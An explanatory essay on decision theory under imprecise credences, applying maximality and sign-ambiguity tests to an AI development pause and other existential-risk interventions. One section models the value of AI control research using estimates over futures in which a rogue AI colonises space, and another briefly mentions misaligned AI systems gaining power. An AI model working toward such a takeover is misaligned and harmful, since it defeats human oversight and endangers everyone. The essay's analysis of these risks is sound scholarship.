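# Decision rules for imprecise credences when an action may raise or lower catastrophic risk

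## The problem: an action that might raise or lower the risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster from which humanity's prospects would never recover. Some people spend their careers or their money trying to reduce such risks, but a fair number of the actions open to them could also increase the risks in other ways. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) uses the example of a pause in the development of advanced AI to ask what a person should believe when there are reasons to expect either effect.

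A pause in AI development could let safety research gain ground on the capabilities of AI systems, and it would give governments longer to prepare. If alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend) is hard enough, a pause may be necessary. But the pause might come too early, while the leading models still differ so much from the dangerous ones that studying them teaches researchers little. Computer chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause, so that capabilities jump when development resumes. Or perhaps only the developers who care about safety would obey, which would give the others more time. DiGiovanni imagines someone who thinks about these arguments at length, consults smart people who disagree, and still can't say whether a pause is more likely to lower existential risk or to raise it. The two cases don't look equally strong to this person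 either. If pressed, the person would guess "lower", but the guess would feel arbitrary.

DiGiovanni offers this as an illustration and does not claim that everyone should be this undecided. Many people are not. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI because they think doom is almost certain without one. In Bostrom's own models, the best policy is often to move quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". He judges policies by the interests of people now alive, not by existential risk, so his warning is only indirectly relevant to the pause example.

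The standard advice for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, adding these up for each option, and taking the option with the highest total. DiGiovanni's undecided person can't follow this advice because they have no single probability to use. Philosophers have proposed several replacement rules. Someone worried about catastrophe will want to know whether any of them ever requires action, or whether they only permit it.

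Pausing AI is one of many actions that could backfire in this way. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that attempts to reduce existential risk are generally prone to backfire. Cutting nuclear stockpiles can weaken a country's ability to retaliate, which makes a first strike more attractive. Research on enhanced pathogens, meant to guard against pandemics, can cause a laboratory outbreak or inform a weapons programme. Work on solar geoengineering (reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth) might persuade politicians that they can cut emissions more slowly. A developer that races to the front of the AI field to keep less careful rivals behind may create dangerous systems sooner. These examples show that such actions can backfire, but not how likely they are to do so. If the chance of backfiring is small and known, expected value can handle the action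 like any other risky one. The hard cases are those where nobody can say how the chance of harm compares with the chance of benefit.

### From Lenman to Greaves

This worry predates the argument about AI. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman used it to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* set out his argument. Many important acts, and a great many trivial ones, change which people later exist. Those people's actions have further effects over the centuries, so the consequences anyone could have foreseen are a tiny fraction of the total. If rightness depends on all the consequences, then for most acts that matter it is close to impossible to tell whether they are right. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the point with a priest's story about Johann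 Kühberger, who said that when they were both boys he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) by splitting the problem in two. Helping an old lady across the road might lead, through a long chain of chance meetings, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But every story in which helping her produces the dictator has an exact counterpart in which walking past her does. Greaves thinks a reasonable person gives the two stories equal weight, so they cancel in the expected values and the foreseeable effects decide the matter. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and regards it as harmless.

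The cancelling depends on some version of the principle of indifference, on which people should give equal credence to possibilities that their evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, rightly as far as the unrestricted version goes, because that version contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to pull a book of unknown colour off a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the probability of red is one half, but if they are all the individual colours, it is far lower. Greaves grants this but answers that some restricted version must still be true, since hardly anyone would stop giving heads and tails equal credence for a coin they know nothing about.

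Complex cluelessness is the kind that causes trouble. Greaves describes it with three conditions on a pair of actions, A and B:

- there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of A would tend to be substantially better than those of B;
- there are some reasons to think the opposite;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population, and that effect could be good or bad. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so we can't appeal to symmetry to give each side a probability of one half. A pause in AI development presents the same problem. It might lower the risk by giving researchers more time, or raise it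 because only the careful developers would stop. These are different kinds of consideration, and neither has a counterpart that cancels it.

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. If so, even the case of the old lady is a problem. By contrast, Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, replies to Lenman on statistical grounds that people have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to turn out better, and can follow those patterns without tracing every effect. That seems a fair reply where a pattern has a track record, but it helps less with an AI pause because there is no series of past AI pauses to learn from.

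Greaves also questions how deep the problem goes. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children meets the same three conditions, and most people make such choices without becoming paralysed. Perhaps the unease would-be donors feel is a mistake or has another source. Either way, someone still has to decide about the pause, and we can ask which choices are reasonable.

### Credence, expected value and the representor

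A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.6 that a pause would lower existential risk thinks this is somewhat more likely than not. A probability function assigns credences to all the relevant propositions, following the laws of probability. If it assigns 0.6 to the proposition that a pause would lower the risk, it must assign 0.4 to the proposition that a pause would not.

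The expected value (EV) of an action is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities under a single probability function. If an action gains 1 unit of value with probability 0.6 and loses 1 unit with probability 0.4, its EV is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, even though neither outcome has a value of 0.2.

Greaves and Mogensen both suggest that when the evidence is as mixed as it is in complex cluelessness, no single function describes a reasonable person's state of mind, because picking one would claim more precision than the evidence supports. They use a set of probability functions instead, and philosophers call that set the person's representor, or credal set. Each function in it is one admissible way of weighing the evidence. Write R for the set. The person's credence in a proposition p is then no longer a number but a collection of numbers:

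R(p) = {Pr(p) : Pr is in R}

The rule "maximise expected value" breaks down here because EV is calculated from a single probability function. With a set of functions, an option can have a different EV under each, and the rule doesn't specify which to use. This would hardly matter if the same option had the highest EV under every function, but in cases of cluelessness, as Greaves models them, which option is best depends on the function used.

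Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put numbers on a case of Mogensen's, in which a donor chooses between bednets and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for a wish, but it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor pays for nets, because the nets may increase the population. The wish has an EV of 6 on every probability function, while the nets have an EV of 15 on the most favourable function and −60 on the least favourable. The nets have a higher EV than the wish on some functions and a lower EV on others, so Kollin and colleagues count the comparison as indeterminate, even though the nets do ten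 times as much direct good.

The same thing can happen when the alternative is to do nothing. An action is sign-ambiguous if its EV is higher than that of doing nothing on some functions in the representor and lower on others, where each function is an admissible reading of the evidence.

### The pause example in numbers

A simplified version of the pause case is enough to compare the rules. Let q be the credence that a pause would lower existential risk. The representor contains functions that give q every value from 0.45 to 0.65, the interval DiGiovanni uses for illustration.

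There are three options: support a pause, oppose it, or do nothing. Supporting is worth +1 if a pause lowers the risk and −1 if it raises it. Opposing is the reverse, and doing nothing is worth 0 either way. These payoffs are illustrative; nobody has measured them. They give

EV(support) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

EV(oppose) = q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 2q

| Value of q | EV(support) | EV(oppose) | EV(do nothing) |
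|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

So EV(support) runs from −0.1 to 0.3 and EV(oppose) from −0.3 to 0.1. Both actions are sign-ambiguous.

The range is not centered on 0.5. DiGiovanni takes this to mean that the person would need stronger evidence to conclude that a pause probably raises the risk than to conclude that it probably lowers it. DiGiovanni admits that the exact endpoints are somewhat arbitrary, and that someone might reasonably hesitate over whether to include 0.42 as well.

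The payoffs are crude in two ways. First, one person's support barely changes the chance of a pause, so the true stakes of supporting or opposing are a tiny fraction of 1. This is harmless, because shrinking all the payoffs by the same factor doesn't change how the options compare. Second, the good and bad outcomes are given equal size. This assumption is more serious, because whether supporting is sign-ambiguous depends on the values of the outcomes as well as on the credences. Suppose a pause that backfires does twice as much harm as a successful one does good. Supporting then has an EV of q − 2(1 − q), or 3q − 2, which is negative whenever q is below two thirds. Every q in the range is below two thirds, so supporting would be worse than doing nothing on every function and would no longer be sign-ambiguous.

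### Permitted, forbidden, required

A decision rule uses the representor to sort options into permitted and forbidden ones. The best-known rule for imprecise credences, maximality, permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in the representor. Other rules use different criteria.

A rule *requires a particular action* if it permits exactly one option. A rule *forbids inaction* if it rules out doing nothing, even if it permits several different actions. A rule that requires support for a pause therefore also forbids inaction. But a rule can forbid inaction without requiring a particular action, for example by permitting either support for the pause or opposition to it and ruling out only doing nothing.

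A stranger rule could require doing nothing, or forbid every option. Greaves considers a restrictive criterion that permits an act only if no alternative has a higher EV on any of the functions. When the functions disagree about which act is best, this criterion permits no act. It forbids inaction, but it also forbids every alternative, so it doesn't help someone who has to choose.

Permitting two options also doesn't imply that they are equally good. On Mogensen's definition, a person is indifferent between two acts only if they have the same EV on every function in the representor. Within the range, supporting and opposing the pause have the same EV only at q = 0.5, so a person permitted to do either would still not be indifferent between them.

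With these three options, someone can comply fully with a rule that forbids doing nothing by campaigning either for a pause or against one. The difference between forbidding inaction and requiring a particular action matters a good deal in practice, because a campaigner who hears that doing nothing is forbidden may take it as an argument for joining the campaign for a pause.

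## Testing whether the sign is unresolved

The rules for imprecise credences affect the decision to support a pause only if the evidence leaves open whether supporting it is better than doing nothing. Someone can be very unsure how much good an action does and still be sure that it does some good on balance.

### The switching value

The test requires finding the switching value, which is the credence at which the EV of acting minus the EV of not acting is zero. The sign is unresolved if the evidence allows credences on both sides of the switching value, and settled if the evidence excludes that value and everything on one side of it.

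In the pause example, the difference is 2q − 1, which is zero at q = 0.5. The person's original range for q, from 0.45 to 0.65, includes values on both sides of 0.5, so the sign is unresolved. If the range were instead 0.52 to 0.65, the difference would run from 0.04 to 0.30. The sign would then be positive, even though the person would still have no single credence.

The width of the range matters less than where it lies relative to 0.50. A range from 0.52 to 0.98 settles the sign despite being wide, while the much narrower range from 0.49 to 0.51 leaves it unresolved. In the borderline case of a range from 0.50 to 0.65, supporting the pause never does worse than doing nothing, so it isn't sign-ambiguous. But the two options tie when q is 0.50, so supporting the pause doesn't dominate doing nothing.

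For other payoffs, let g be the gain if the action works and h the harm if it backfires. The difference is qg − (1 − q)h, and the switching value is

q = h / (g + h)

For a pause whose harm is twice its gain, this gives the two thirds found earlier. With g = 1, h = 2 and q = 0.52, the difference is 0.52 − 0.96 = −0.44. If the person is also unsure how the harm compares with the gain, the switching value is itself imprecise. Suppose that on some functions in the representor the harm is half the gain, and on others it is double. The switching value then lies anywhere from one third to two thirds, and the range from 0.52 to 0.65 for q no longer settles the sign.

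Testing the sign requires taking the difference in risk on each function, because comparing the ranges of risk with and without the action can mislead. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe anywhere from 5% to 30% without a pause, and anywhere from 4% to 29% with one. The ranges overlap almost completely, but if the risk is one percentage point lower with the pause on every function, the sign is settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* notes that summaries such as ranges leave out information that the full set of functions contains. An action is sign-ambiguous only if it raises the risk on some functions and lowers it on others, however widely the functions differ on how likely a catastrophe is.

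### What fixes the range

The verdict on the pause depends on whether the range reaches below 0.5, so we need to say what belongs in the range. The philosopher Jim Joyce, whom Elga quotes and argues against in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, holds that imprecise credences are the proper response to unspecific evidence, and that the representor contains all the credence functions "that the evidence does not exclude". Elga also quotes Isaac Levi, who thought that a definite number would be unwarranted and arbitrary on some evidence.

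By Joyce's standard, 0.45 stays in the range unless something in the evidence excludes it. Roger White formulated one explicit account of what excludes a credence, the Chance Grounding Thesis, which Mogensen discusses. Under this thesis, a person's credence should cover every objective chance that their evidence leaves open. If all someone knows about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95, their credence in heads should cover that whole interval. It's unclear what the objective chance that a pause lowers existential risk would even be, but our evidence surely doesn't confine it to a narrow band. The thesis would therefore make the pause sign-ambiguous, along with most other ambitious attempts to reduce existential risk.

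Joyce found a counterexample that shows the thesis is false. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn. Each coin has a black side and a grey side, and for every coin that favours grey, another favours black by the same amount. The evidence leaves open a wide range of chances for grey, but the credence in grey should be exactly 0.5 because the biases balance. For example, if half the coins have a 0.2 chance of landing grey and half have a 0.8 chance, the credence should be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Nobody knows of any such pairing among the ways a pause could turn out, so the counterexample doesn't give us a precise credence for the pause, but it does remove the simplest argument for a very wide range of credences. According to Mogensen, Joyce made no concrete suggestion for what should replace the thesis.

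A usable representor must also leave out some functions that are logically compatible with the evidence. Suppose someone starts with every possible opinion about a coin's bias, including ones that barely respond to evidence, and then sees the coin land heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. For any credence in heads strictly between 0 and 1, at least one of those starting opinions still yields it after the tosses. The range of credences is therefore unchanged, and no number of further tosses will narrow it. Choosing which functions to leave out takes judgement.

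Mogensen argues that a reasonable person's credences are spread widely enough to leave the choice between bednets and granting wishes unresolved, but he admits he can't prove it. Philosophers have no workable theory of how imprecise credences should depend on evidence. Even with one, people don't always know what their evidence is, so they might be unable to tell whether a given probability function belongs in the set that represents their credences. He therefore appeals to intuition and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. That seems too quick for the pause, because the verdict depends on whether the range stops at 0.52 or at 0.45, and few people have a firm intuition about that. But anyone who says the sign is settled should still explain which evidence rules out the opposite sign.

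Some philosophers would rather not use a range of credences at all. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, argue that imprecise credences conflict with another of Joyce's views, that accuracy is what makes credences rational. A scoring rule measures accuracy with a penalty, such as the squared distance between a credence and the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). That rule is strictly proper, meaning that someone with credence 0.6, for example, expects a smaller penalty from holding 0.6 than any other number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use an impossibility theorem to show that imprecise credences have no strictly proper scoring rule. This is a problem for Joyce, but people who don't think accuracy is what makes credences rational can accept the theorem and keep their ranges. DiGiovanni can do this because he thinks performance alone can't tell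 us which beliefs are rational, and he defends imprecise credences mainly as a way to avoid arbitrary choices.

### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni also argued in 2025, and clarified in 2026, that for the distant future the ranges are wide enough to leave the sign unresolved in almost every case. The argument concerns people who want to do good impartially, giving weight to everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live. These people face what he calls unawareness, meaning that many consequences of their actions have never occurred to them and they picture many others only in outline, such as "a misaligned AI takes over".

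The argument has three premises:

1. To be justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher EV.
2. If our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no basis for expecting this idealised self to give one action a higher EV than the other, a lower one or the same.
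3. Our picture of the consequences is in fact that coarse for any two actions.

It follows that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds.

Asking what an idealised self would say is less demanding than it sounds. DiGiovanni clarifies that we only have to expect that the idealised self would favour an action, and that a rough, informal weighing can support that expectation. He doesn't deny that there are reasons for particular actions. For example, saving a child from malaria is a reason to fund bednets. But he claims that the balance of all the reasons doesn't favour either option.

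DiGiovanni argues in two steps that coarse pictures lead to incomparable actions. He first argues against giving such actions precise expected values, because the values we care about depend on unspecified details of the outcomes. He then argues that we shouldn't always force ourselves to make a less formal "best guess" either.

Most of the evidence is for the premise that our picture is this coarse. We know little about how superintelligent AI or a civilisation spread across space would work, and we get almost no feedback on our guesses about them. Past judgements have also changed sign. For example, people who warned early about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged others to found companies that build it. The considerations we know about are also a biased sample, because they depend on what people find interesting and whom they talk to. DiGiovanni thinks there are positive grounds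 for expecting weighty effects in both directions, with no clear way to balance them. He stresses that he isn't relying on the bare possibility that unknown effects point the other way.

If the conclusion is right and someone can't compare the total consequences of two actions, a concern for those consequences doesn't require them to support a pause. Honesty, compassion and loyalty to family can still guide them.

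DiGiovanni quantifies this by dividing each coarse outcome into more specific scenarios and giving each scenario a value. The representor then contains many probability distributions over the scenarios. The test for the sign is the same as before, except that the values of the coarse outcomes can now vary along with the credences.

### An AI safety intervention in numbers

DiGiovanni's worked case is research on AI control, meaning methods to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have the wrong aims. He assumes that the long-term future will soon settle into one of four states, and that the research matters only by changing their probabilities. Its EV compared with doing nothing is then the sum, over the four states, of the change in probability times the value. These are his ranges, which he describes as wild guesses:

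| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI colonises space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans colonise space | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans colonise space | whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

In one set of estimates, the research cuts the probability of a rogue AI future by 0.02. Of this, 0.01 goes to benevolent humans, 0.001 to malevolent humans and 0.009 to the remaining futures. The four futures have values of 0.7 (rogue AI), 2 (benevolent humans), −0.2 (malevolent humans) and 0 (anything else). The EV of the research is

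−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058

If a benevolent human future is worth 0.2, the EV falls to −0.0122. The switching value is 1.42, about twice the value of a rogue AI future. It is that high because only half of the probability taken from rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, while most of the rest goes to futures worth nothing. The EV is negative even if a benevolent human future is worth as much as a rogue AI one. With both at 0.7, it is −0.0072.

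DiGiovanni gives two further pairs of estimates. In one, control research might raise the chance of a rogue AI future where it was meant to lower it. In the other it lowers that chance as intended, but most of the probability may go to bad futures of another sort. Solving for the switching value in each pair gives the last column:

| What varies | Favourable estimate | Unfavourable estimate | Sign changes at |
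|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a benevolent human future | 2.0 (EV 0.0058) | 0.2 (EV −0.0122) | 1.42 |
| Change in the probability of rogue AI | −0.005 (EV 0.0005) | 0.005 (EV −0.0045) | −0.004 |
| Probability moved to benevolent humans | 0.0020 (EV 0.0010) | 0.0004 (EV −0.0003) | 0.00075 |

On the middle row's estimates, research that cuts the probability of a rogue AI future by 0.003 is still worse than doing nothing, because it also lowers the probability of "anything else", which has a value of 0.5 in that row.

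The ranges are guesses, so the model won't persuade anyone who has narrower ones, but it does help locate the disagreement. If control research only moved probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans, and a benevolent human future were worth more on every function, the sign would be positive whatever the exact numbers. So someone who thinks the sign is settled could defend those two claims, or argue that the side effects are too small to matter.

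Someone who only wants to prevent an AI takeover can ignore the column of values. DiGiovanni's range for the change in the probability of takeover still includes zero. Control research might speed up the development of more capable systems, make companies complacent, or attract people who would have done something more useful. But these questions concern the next few years and organisations we can observe, so we could use evidence to narrow that range much more easily than to work out what a rogue AI future is worth.

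### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Greaves accepts that, in cases of simple cluelessness, effects nobody can foresee are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and we can base our decision on the effects we do foresee.

DiGiovanni thinks the assumption that unknown effects cancel fails once we start learning about effects we had missed. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences) and assumes that the campaign's unknown effects cancel. She then discovers that public sympathy for AI systems could help misaligned ones gain power. She now has to consider whether the remaining unknown effects are worse than she thought, and by how much. If she can infer anything about them from this discovery, she can no longer assume that they cancel exactly, and she has no clear way to work out what to assume instead.

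Defenders of cancelling give the example of two piles of heavy objects hidden from view. There are weak reasons to think the left pile is heavier and different weak reasons to think the right one is. It seems sensible to say that the piles have equal expected weight, even though they almost certainly don't weigh the same. Opponents reply that if the reasons truly cancelled, and a breeze then carried a little dust from the left pile to the right, the dust should be enough to make us bet on the right pile. Many people would accept that bet, but it is harder to accept that an equally trivial consideration should decide whether to support a pause, when the main arguments on each side are weighty and of different kinds.

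I would not want the dispute to rest entirely on exact cancelling, though.

The unknown effects of an action need to cancel only approximately to settle the sign of the total, if the foreseeable effects are large compared with what remains. For example, if the foreseeable effects are worth 0.10 and the unknown ones total between −0.02 and 0.02, the overall value is positive on every probability function. For impartial altruists, however, the unknown effects may be far larger than the foreseeable ones, because they extend over the whole future.

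### Whether a best guess will do

The person in the pause example would guess "lower" if pressed, and many people think that person should simply act on the guess. Part of the argument is that superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting political events, give precise probabilities for very messy questions and do clearly better than chance. If intuitions about which actions help are even slightly better than chance, ignoring them seems to discard useful information.

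DiGiovanni replies that no one has tested these intuitions on the far future, and that they may depend on things other than the truth, such as which arguments circulate among one's friends. Critics answer that people also trusted forecasters about 2027 before those forecasters had been tested on it, and that questions get gradually harder from dice to elections to the far future. They're right that there is no sharp boundary, but a slightly informative intuition might only raise the bottom of the range from 0.45 to 0.47, which would leave the sign unresolved. To resolve it, the forecasting record would have to support a larger correction, which seems more likely for the effects of a pause over ten years than over a million.

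Another way to get a single number is to weight the functions in the representor and average them. Carr (2019) defends a related but more careful idea, that precise credences combined with uncertainty about what the evidence supports can replace imprecise ones. For example, someone might be 30% confident that the evidence supports a credence of 0.45 and 70% confident that it supports 0.60, which averages to 0.555. DiGiovanni objects that the weights need justification too, and someone who had no good reason to choose 0.555 in the first place may have none for choosing 30% and 70%.

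Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how one describes the possibilities. If q ranges from 0.40 to 0.59, its midpoint is 0.495, just below the switching value of 0.5, so supporting the pause looks slightly worse than doing nothing. The same range can be expressed in odds, the probability that a pause lowers the risk divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds run from 0.667 to 1.439, and their midpoint of 1.053 corresponds to a q of 0.513, so supporting the pause looks slightly better. The choice of method doesn't always matter, since both methods give a q above 0.5 for the range from 0.45 to 0.65.

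Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving the long-term future great weight, don't think unawareness calls for special treatment. They see it as another way of lacking information, and think we can still make trade-offs between the possibilities. They also doubt that any reasonable representor contains a probability function on which work against AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how easily such work can backfire. Because there is no agreed theory of what belongs in a representor, this disagreement probably has to be argued one intervention at a time.

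Other defenders of best guesses find it hard to imagine someone being undecided. If the two cases aren't equally strong, they say, one must be stronger, and a person who keeps changing their mind has a credence that shifts as they reflect and can act on the one they hold when they stop. They add that people often have good reasons they can't state, as when mathematicians sense that a conjecture is true long before it is proved. But mathematicians eventually find out whether they were right and can learn which hunches to trust, and nobody has had that kind of practice with the far future, which weakens the comparison.

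*A case for ignoring unawareness* discusses another reply, which is pragmatic. If the unawareness argument is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over another, so we lose nothing by assuming that it's wrong. This reply works only if impartial consequences are the sole source of reasons. Suppose someone would have to mislead the public to get a pause. If the consequences of pausing and not pausing are incomparable, the dishonesty is a reason not to campaign for the pause, and nothing outweighs it. Assuming that the argument is wrong could then lead this person to do something they have good reason to avoid.

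### Where everyday choices come out

Critics have also objected that the argument proves too much, since nobody has considered every possible effect of eating a sandwich, yet we don't suspend judgement about whether to eat one. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how sandwiches affect people and have eaten a great many safely. He grants that we're unaware of some effects, but says no reasonable assumption about them changes the verdict. His opponents reply that unknown effects lie outside our understanding by definition, so we can't claim to know that they are small. This seems too strict, because a long record of people eating sandwiches safely is evidence about all the effects on the person eating, including those nobody has thought of.

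*The Train to Arbitraryland* (Buhler, 2026) explores where the line between resolved and unresolved signs falls through a story about a train bound for a country where people's impartial preferences are no better justified than the opposite ones. Each station is a choice, and the choices become steadily less clear. The first is whether to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction, which the story assumes to be bad. The next two are whether to stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to kill everyone and whether to stop a group of bioengineers with the same aim. Realistic choices, such as whether to try to persuade the US government to take nuclear extinction risks more seriously, come much later.

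What makes the later stations harder is that people might learn from a disaster they survive. *The Train to Arbitraryland* compares this to putting out every small forest fire, which can make later fires worse. A simple calculation shows when the effect matters. Suppose an attack on humanity would succeed with probability s. Humanity otherwise has an 80% chance of surviving everything that comes later, and living through the attack would raise that chance by d. Stopping the attack leaves the chance of long-run survival at 0.8. Letting it go ahead makes the chance

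(1 − s)(0.8 + d)

Since d can't be more than 0.2, stopping the attack is better whenever s is above 0.2, however much the survivors would learn. If s is only 0.01, the sign changes once d reaches about 0.008, which would be hard to rule out with evidence. This calculation counts only long-run survival. Anyone who also cares about the people a failed attack would kill has a strong further reason to stop it.

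A reader of the story objected that the extinction button is clear only because its description includes the long-term result. That is fair for the first station, but it doesn't apply to the attack with a high chance of success, whose sign is settled even though some uncertainty remains. Buhler accepts that DiGiovanni may well be right about every choice people actually face, and suggests looking for exceptions by starting from the clear cases and adding complications one at a time. For a real intervention, listing ways it could backfire isn't enough to show that its sign is unresolved. It is also necessary to ask how likely or how harmful the backfiring would need to be, and whether the evidence rules that out.

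### Vague endpoints

DiGiovanni concedes that the edges of a representor are vague, and his critics ask why two arbitrary endpoints are any better than one arbitrary number. He thinks any formal description of a vague state of mind has to set some arbitrary boundaries, but that choosing one credence from within the range is worse because it adds an opinion that the evidence doesn't support.

The vagueness matters more the closer it comes to the switching value. If the person in the pause example can't decide whether the range starts at 0.42 or 0.45, the sign is unresolved either way. If the range starts somewhere between 0.48 and 0.52, it is vague whether the sign is unresolved. Mogensen mentions treating the representor as a fuzzy set, to which functions can belong by degrees. A function with q = 0.49 might belong to degree 0.3. This describes the person's hesitation more accurately, but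 they still have to decide whether a function that only partly belongs is enough to rule out saying that supporting the pause is better than doing nothing.

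## Comparing options two at a time: maximality

If a person's representor doesn't settle whether a pause would help or harm in expectation, they need a decision rule that doesn't require a single expected value for each option. Mogensen, DiGiovanni, and Kollin et al. all start from maximality, which compares options two at a time.

### The rule and its two versions

Maximality builds on a principle that few people would reject. If option a has a higher EV than option b on every function in the representor R, a person should prefer a to b. Maximality adds that nothing less than this is enough for a strict preference:

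a is preferred to b if and only if EV(a) > EV(b) on every Pr in R

The rule then permits an option as long as the person doesn't prefer anything else on the menu to it:

permitted options = {a in the menu : no b in the menu is preferred to a}

For this second step, Kollin and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who studied how to choose when a ranking leaves some options uncompared. An option is "maximal" if no other option outranks it, and "best" if it ranks at least as high as every other option. In a complete ranking the maximal options are also the best ones, but an incomplete ranking can have several maximal options and no best one. The statistician Peter Walley applied the idea to imprecise probabilities in 1991.

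The formula above is Mogensen's version. Kollin and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, on which a is better than b if its EV is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. The versions differ only when two options have equal EV on some function in the representor. In the borderline case where q, the credence that a pause would lower existential risk, runs from 0.50 to 0.65, all three options have equal EV at 0.50, so Mogensen's version permits all of them. On Kollin and colleagues' version, supporting the pause is better than both alternatives and is therefore required.

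This makes little difference to the pause, since nobody can say whether their range stops at exactly 0.50. It matters more for an action that helps on some functions and changes nothing on the rest, such as a precaution with no downside against a disaster that has zero probability on some of the functions. Mogensen's version permits skipping the precaution even though taking it is no worse on any function, so the weaker requirement seems better here.

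The main attraction of maximality is that it "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none", as Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele put it in a passage Mogensen quotes. Any other rule that ranks options in pairs by their EVs will sometimes require a person to prefer one option even though an admissible reading of the evidence doesn't favour it. Kollin and colleagues add an argument for consequentialists. If one option is better than another only when the functions agree, then forbidding an option when no other is better would make permissibility depend on something other than goodness, and a consequentialist has no obvious reason to accept that.

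### The pause under maximality

With the original range for q, 0.45 to 0.65, there are three pairs to check:

| Pair | At q = 0.45 | At q = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Support or do nothing | Doing nothing is ahead by 0.1 | Supporting is ahead by 0.3 |
| Oppose or do nothing | Opposing is ahead by 0.1 | Doing nothing is ahead by 0.3 |
| Support or oppose | Opposing is ahead by 0.2 | Supporting is ahead by 0.6 |

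The winner changes in every row, so no option dominates another and maximality permits all three.

Maximality permits doing nothing, even though one campaign or the other has a higher EV on every function except the one with q = 0.5. It forbids an option only if a single alternative has a higher EV on every function. Supporting has a higher EV than doing nothing only when q is above 0.5, and opposing only when q is below 0.5, so neither rules it out. E-admissibility, which compares an option with the whole menu at once, can treat such cases differently.

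Maximality can also require a particular action. If a pause that backfires does twice as much harm as a successful pause does good, supporting has a negative EV across the range. Opposing has an EV of 2 − 3q, which falls from 0.65 at the bottom of the range to 0.05 at the top. Opposing therefore dominates both alternatives, so maximality requires it, even though the person is as unsure as before about whether a pause would work.

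### Doing nothing has no special status

Maximality does not support the common view that someone who can't show that an intervention helps should leave things alone. In the pause case, it permits doing nothing on the same terms as supporting or opposing a pause, and it puts no extra burden of proof on the person who acts. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* makes the related point that "doing nothing" is itself doing something, with a relatively small direct effect on the world.

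The value of 0 for doing nothing is only a baseline and doesn't imply that doing nothing is safe. On each function, counting the background risk of catastrophe would lower the EVs of all three options equally, and maximality, like the test of the sign, depends only on the differences between options' EVs. So the rule neither rewards an option for having a predictable outcome nor penalises one for having a wide range of EVs.

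Maximality also doesn't always permit inaction when an action's effects are very uncertain. If an action's EV could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000 above that of doing nothing, maximality forbids doing nothing, however uncertain the size of the benefit is.

Adding an option can also remove the permission to do nothing. Suppose the person could spend the same afternoon on a favour worth 0.01 on every function. The favour dominates doing nothing, so the rule now forbids doing nothing. It still permits both campaigns, since each has an EV well above 0.01 on some functions. Mogensen describes the general feature that the rule can permit two options when they are the only ones, but forbid just one of them once a third is available. Whether maximality permits a campaigner to stay at home therefore depends on what other options there are. But for anyone who counts all the consequences until the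 end of time, it is hard to find a favour whose value is positive on every function.

### No preference is different from a tie

Two options can both be permitted without being equally good, and slightly improving one of them shows why. If two options are exactly equal, any improvement to one makes it better than the other.

Suppose the campaign for a pause also trains some safety researchers, a side benefit worth 0.05 on every function. The EV of supporting becomes 2q − 0.95, which runs from −0.05 to 0.35. The improved campaign dominates the original campaign, but it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because its EV is still negative at the bottom of the range. The person had no preference between campaigning and doing nothing before the improvement and has none after it. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening. A side benefit of more than 0.1, however, would make supporting better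 than doing nothing on every function.

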